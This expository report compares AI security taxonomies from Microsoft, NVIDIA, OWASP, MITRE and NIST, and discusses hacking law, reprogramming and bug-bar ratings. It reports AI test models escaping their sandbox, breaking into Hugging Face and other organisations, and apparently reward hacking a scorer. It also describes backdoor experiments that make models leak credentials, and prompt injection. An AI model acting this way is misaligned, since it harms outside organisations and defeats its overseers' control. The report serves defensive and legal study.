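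In 2025, the Red Team had classified all three of these failures as existing rather than novel. It also found that two of the new entries, session context contamination and capability disclosure, were useful to attackers, but the announcement includes no comparable results for the six multi-agent failures that the first version called novel. The most likely reason is that few working systems yet have many agents that outsiders can reach. The Red Team added a multi-agent failure in 2026, so it evidently still expects such failures to matter.

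Microsoft says the year's testing confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others, but doesn't identify the falsified ones in the announcement. It also describes frequency only in words, such as "very high", without giving the number of tests. OWASP at least publishes incident counts for its language model list, though they are incomplete. But Microsoft's Red Team works on systems from the inside and sees attacks that would never reach a public database.

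The taxonomy's advice about human approval follows from the tests. The software should split a compound action into parts before asking for approval and base its description of each part on the actual command, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's own description. It should also require more scrutiny for actions that are hard to undo. Microsoft presents the taxonomy as an aid to threat modelling and warns against using it as a compliance checklist, which is one way OWASP's lists have come to be used.

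### The open-weight taxonomy with NVIDIA

Microsoft's newest terms concern open-weight models, whose weights (the values a model learns in training) anyone can download and modify. On 16 October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint whitepaper with NVIDIA, which was also a partner in the 2020 matrix. The two companies call their scheme the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy.

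According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), it has 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. These categories are subject areas, whereas Microsoft separated attacks from accidents in 2019 and the Red Team separated novel failures from existing ones in 2025. The term has also changed from "failure mode" to "risk", which OWASP uses too.

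Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that openness changes who has to provide a model's safeguards, but doesn't by itself make the model more or less dangerous. A company that sells access to a closed model can filter requests and watch for abuse, whereas someone who downloads an open model has to do this themselves, and can also remove its safety training.

The closest link to the 2019 list is tampering with downloaded models, which that list covers in its supply chain entry. The new advice is to use cryptographic signatures to confirm that a downloaded file matches the one its developer published, before testing how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, the company should record that as an unresolved risk.

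Testing alone would miss a well-hidden backdoor, and two recent experiments support this. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted one in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the trigger appeared inside a coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials. In a controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

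A signature would reveal that such a copy isn't the original, but it would not help if the original developer had planted the backdoor. Researchers at F5 Labs raise this concern about open-weight models whose training data is secret. In that case, the buyer needs the 2019 list's idea of a malicious provider, or something like it, because checking the file can't show whether the developer is trustworthy.

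By 1 December, Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, had integrated the taxonomy into its Safety Index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The index covers proprietary models as well as the open-weight models that are the whitepaper's subject. It also tests legitimate requests alongside harmful ones, to show whether a safer model has merely become less helpful.

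On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing a model's risks, with contributions from Microsoft, Cisco, Scale AI, Hugging Face and others. This is weaker evidence of adoption because the taxonomy's own creators led the work. NVIDIA was also buying Hugging Face, and a company that helped build the tools doesn't necessarily use the vocabulary elsewhere.

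The Safety Index's use of the scheme still counts for more than a citation would, since a developer who wants a good score has to pay attention to the categories behind it. But six weeks after publication this is only one index, and no document yet connects the scheme to ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy or the OWASP lists. The wording may also change, because Microsoft and NVIDIA keep the taxonomy on GitHub, where anyone can propose revisions. They plan further papers on the systems and applications built around a model.

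## Parts of Microsoft's scheme that others left out

Other frameworks share little with Microsoft's 2019 list beyond the names of attacks. Four other things Microsoft published that November hardly spread: a single table for attacks and accidents, a column on authorised access, an entry on reprogramming, and a supplement to its bug bar.

### Attacks and accidents in one table

The two halves of the table, attacks and unintentional failures, were only loosely connected. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed what it compromises and analysed the attacker's knowledge and access. For each of the six unintentional failures, they listed only what it compromises, which was always "safety of the system".

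Microsoft was also the first to drop the half of its scheme that covered unintentional failures. In the bug bar supplement, published the same month as the scheme, Marshall and colleagues included only malicious behaviour that would lead to "a security incident and/or deployment of a fix". That makes sense for a response team, which can issue a patch or block an account but can't do much about accidental causes such as fog. The Threat Matrix followed a year later, and its ATT&CK format had no place for accidents either.

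The six failures mostly stayed in the AI safety research they came from. NIST covers similar ground in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which is separate from its taxonomy of attacks. The framework calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected changes in its environment, which is close to the opposite of the distributional shift failure. But the framework describes qualities organisations should aim for, so analysts can't use it to label a particular failure.

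Microsoft later grouped attacks and accidents together again, but more loosely. The 2026 version of its severity classification for AI systems includes a list of content problems, such as hate speech and unfair treatment of demographic groups, which Microsoft attributes to "system malfunctions or malicious use". Microsoft decides whether to investigate reports of these problems but doesn't rate their severity.

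Unfair treatment had been a gap in the 2019 list. In January 2020, Adam Shostack noted on the Shostack + Friends Blog that an earlier Microsoft document had named recognising bias as an engineering challenge, but that the new ones had very little on it. He thought distributional shift might cover some cases, but a system can also learn bias from data that represents the world accurately.

There are good reasons to treat attacks and accidents separately. Attackers study a defence and change tactics, so a system that copes with bad weather may still fail against them. Different people also work on the two problems. Shostack liked the attempt to unify them, but pointed out that even among the attacks, the people worried about model inversion are probably not the ones worried about software dependencies.

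Ordinary mistakes and successful attacks often come from the same underlying weakness. In their 2018 paper on law, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an argument by Gilmer and colleagues that any system with a test error above zero will also have adversarial examples. If so, reducing ordinary mistakes and resisting attacks are partly the same job. The paper also discusses a drone that causes damage because someone has misled its image recognition system. A court would have to decide whether the manufacturer was negligent, but in 2018 there was no industry standard for judging this, either for adversarial examples or for reward hacking.

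### The break-ins of 2026

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) recount in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert, that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards in July 2026. The test environment's only link to the outside was through third-party software. The models found a flaw in that software on 9 July, reached the internet and two days later broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days.

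Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access.

The intrusion was an attack for Hugging Face but an unintentional failure for OpenAI, since nobody had told the models to do it. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source until days later. In the meantime, an outside analyst could not have known whether it belonged in the intentional or the unintentional half of Microsoft's table.

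Reward hacking is probably the best match for the OpenAI case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked. The Anthropic case is closer to Microsoft's "side effects", since Anthropic's models may have treated real companies as part of the exercise.

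There is no evidence yet that the break-ins led a security framework to add reward hacking, but most of the latest editions were published too early to include it. NIST's is from March 2025 and OWASP's agent list is from December 2025. Microsoft (2026) revised its agent taxonomy on 4 June, adding goal hijacking, in which instructions from someone else redirect the agent. OWASP's "rogue agents" may be the closest entry to reward hacking, and it predates the break-ins.

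Two schemes came out afterwards. OWASP's language model list of 3 August has no entry on reward hacking. The nearest entry, Excessive Agency, rose to third place, but the edition is very unlikely to have been a response to Anthropic's disclosure, which came only days earlier. Microsoft and NVIDIA's open-weight taxonomy of October has five broad categories, none specifically for systems that pursue the wrong aim.

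MITRE could add the agents' methods to ATLAS, which already has an entry on escaping an isolated environment. But ATLAS's tactics assume an attacker with goals, so ATLAS would not explain why a company's own agent had started attacking.

### The access column

The summary table of the 2019 list marks each attack yes or no under the heading "Violates traditional technological notion of access/authorization?" Seven of the eleven attacks are marked no. The reasons appear only in the PDF edition. For a perturbation attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that the attacker prepares the altered image offline and then submits it as any legitimate user would. They are less sure about some of the attacks marked yes. For example, they say that whether a provider that recovers its customer's data has an "access or authorization problem" depends on the contract between them.

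The column was partly for lawyers. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also makes it a separate offence to damage a computer by sending it code or commands. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applied both offences to eight of the eleven attacks, assuming that the attacker was a legitimate user of a paid service with terms based on Google's.

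Federal appeals courts disagreed about the access offence. Three said a user exceeds authorised access only by getting round a technical barrier, while four said breaking the terms of service could be enough.

| Attack | 2019 list: breaks access rules? | Access offence, narrow view | Access offence, broad view | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation (evasion) | No | No | No | No |
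| Model inversion | No | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | No | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | No | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2019 column agrees with the narrow view in all eight rows. Evasion is the clearest example of an attack that violates the law on neither view, because it bypasses no technical barrier and the assumed terms prohibit copying and reverse engineering, not misleading queries. In one case, researchers got ransomware past the antivirus product Cylance by adding harmless code from a games repository to it. Exploiting a bug in the software underneath the model is the clearest example of an attack that violates the law on either view, because the attacker breaks through a technical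 barrier.

An attack marked "no" in the 2019 column may still be illegal. Poisoning and reprogramming need no forbidden access, but Siva Kumar and colleagues think that both damage the system. Their reasoning on reprogramming is debatable, because the attacker only sends queries and leaves the model unchanged, as in evasion, where they find no damage. In 2018, four of the list's five authors had taken a broader view of damage, suggesting that prosecutors could treat an altered image of a cheque as code and the money the bank lost as the damage.

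Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would take the narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of an officer who searched a police database for information to sell. They argued that terms of service deter honest researchers more than criminals. They thought such a ruling would improve security, because companies could no longer rely on those terms and would have to build technical defences.

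The Court did take the narrow view in June 2021, but left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of access. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* notes that in 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research.

The law on newer attacks is unsettled. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, examines several types of prompt injection. A Lawfare article argues that manipulating an AI system can be a computer crime, while Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* presents indirect injection as a gap in the law.

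For the July break-ins, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company that disables a model's safeguards could be liable for recklessly causing damage. But the provision they quote applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so a prosecutor would still have to show intent to gain access. They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread without further direction from him, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. No court has ruled on how to determine intent when an AI system breaks in.

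MISP's copy of the list is the only outside catalogue discussed here that has the column. The correct entries depend on the country, the contract and the latest ruling, so an international catalogue would have to keep revising them. Shostack also found the column unclear. He argued that tampering with an X-ray is already a traditional technical misuse, and that "misuse" and "traditional notions" needed precise definitions.

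### Reprogramming

Reprogramming makes a trained model do a different job without changing the model. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) describes it as finding a program p, which the attacker adds to the input, such that

h_out(F(h_in(x))) ≈ G(x)

Here F is the model and G is the task the attacker wants done. The function h_in combines the attacker's input x with p in a form the model accepts, and h_out translates the model's answer. In the experiment with squares, h_in placed the grid inside the specially computed frame p, F was the object recogniser, and h_out converted the label "white shark" to the number three.

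Unlike an evasion attack, which succeeds when the model is wrong, reprogramming succeeds when the model correctly performs a task the attacker chose, and the same program has to work for every input. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed and colleagues warned that attackers could use reprogramming to steal computing power, turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots, or carry out tasks that violate a provider's ethical principles.

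*Security Matters* (2018), one of the two attack surveys that Microsoft's list cites, already had a section on reprogramming. Researchers then found legitimate uses for it. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) describes earlier work that repurposed image recognisers for medical tasks such as detecting melanoma, where there is often too little data to retrain a model. The paper extends the method to text and protein sequences.

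None of the ATLAS entries, NIST classes or OWASP risks compared in earlier sections uses the name "reprogramming". Language models are probably the main reason. Anyone can give a chatbot a new task by typing it, so a model doing something its creator never planned is no longer a sign of an attack. The remaining concerns are whether the task breaks the provider's rules (jailbreaking) or serves someone other than the user (prompt injection).

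Microsoft's own documents suggest that reprogramming is closer to injection than to jailbreaking. The 2019 bug bar supplement has an entry called "Neural Net Reprogramming", but its example is a face recognition service with weak access controls that outsiders build into harmful apps. That is ordinary misuse, since the model still recognises faces. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) has no entry on reprogramming, but its "command injection" category includes making a model "perform a completely different task" through text or specially designed images. By 2026 Microsoft had renamed that category "prompt injection".

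Neither term fits theft of computing power well. *Mondrian* (2023), a paper on cheating the pricing of language model services, still treats reprogramming as a separate attack. It points out that an attacker could use reprogramming to build their own service on top of someone else's model.

### The bug bar and its public counterparts

A bug bar helps a company decide which reported flaws to fix first. In Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues*, a "critical" flaw may disclose sensitive information, and an "important" one may make a system unusable with no known workaround.

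Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that the 2019 supplement gave each machine learning vulnerability a rating of this kind. The edition on Microsoft's documentation site describes nine threats, with business risks and examples, but has no ratings. The ratings appeared in the 2023 classification. The 2026 version rates the main types of flaw as follows.

| Flaw | What the rating depends on | Ratings |
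|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection; input perturbation | Whether the attacker can steal another user's data or act on their behalf | Critical if the victim does nothing; important if the victim has to click something |
| Model theft | How confidential the model is | Critical, important or low |
| Reconstructing training data; inferring a sensitive attribute | How confidential the training data is | Important, moderate or low |
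| Membership inference; property inference | How confidential the training data is | Moderate or low |

Microsoft would rate copying a bank's confidential fraud detector as critical, but copying a public model with the same queries as low. It also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Microsoft's 2023 rules exclude attacks that affect only the attacker. Someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them has not found a vulnerability under these rules, although ATLAS would record the method as a jailbreak. Microsoft counted extracting a system's hidden instructions as a vulnerability in 2023 but had stopped by 2026, while OWASP still lists hidden context exposure among its ten main risks. These positions may be compatible, because a leak can help an attacker without being something Microsoft would patch.

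Microsoft's severity classification has also moved away from the wording of the 2019 list. It still used "model stealing" in 2023 but had changed this to "model theft" by 2026. Microsoft said in 2023 that its categories resembled those of ATLAS, OWASP and NIST but did not always match them one to one.

No public scheme does quite the same job. The closest ones divide it between them:

- CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, names types of flaw without rating them. Its entry on adversarial perturbations, CWE-1039, dates from 2018, before Microsoft's list. Later entries cover untrusted text in prompts and unchecked output from generative AI.
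- The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, records flaws in particular products. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the Proofpoint email filter was the first case in it of an exploited flaw in a machine learning system.
- OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System project starts from CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws, and adjusts it for features of agents such as autonomy and the use of tools.

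Flaws in models are hard to record product by product. CERT, a US centre that studies attacks, once issued a single warning that covered most machine learning classifiers, because the weakness came from the way people train them. Most recorded AI flaws are more ordinary. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 1,243 flaws in tools and applications for language models, about a fifth of its total, and finds that code injection and similar conventional bugs dominate. Trend Micro sells security products, but its finding is consistent with the idea that existing scoring methods cover much of the problem.

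In a 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and three colleagues who later co-wrote the 2019 list called for a shared method of rating threats. They suggested borrowing from DREAD, which scores an attack by its damage, reliability, ease of launch, number of affected users and ease of discovery. The bug bar gave Microsoft such a method, but other companies can't simply adopt its ratings, because they depend on how Microsoft classifies its own data and models.

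### Names and versions

On 16 January 2020, Shostack added a note to his review saying that it would be "great to name and version these models" so that people could discuss them more precisely. The 2019 list already needed this, because its PDF and web editions differ despite having the same date, November 2019. Reward hacking is number 1 among the unintentional failures in the PDF and number 12 in the web edition. In the PDF's summary of backdoors, the backdoored algorithm "doesn't work unless triggered", which contradicts the full definition, where the model performs well until someone shows it the trigger. The web edition corrects the summary without mentioning the change.

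Siva Kumar and colleagues called the list a living document, but the web edition has no version number, so a reader can't tell from the page which version an earlier writer used. Microsoft did label the 2026 revision of its agent taxonomy version 2.0.
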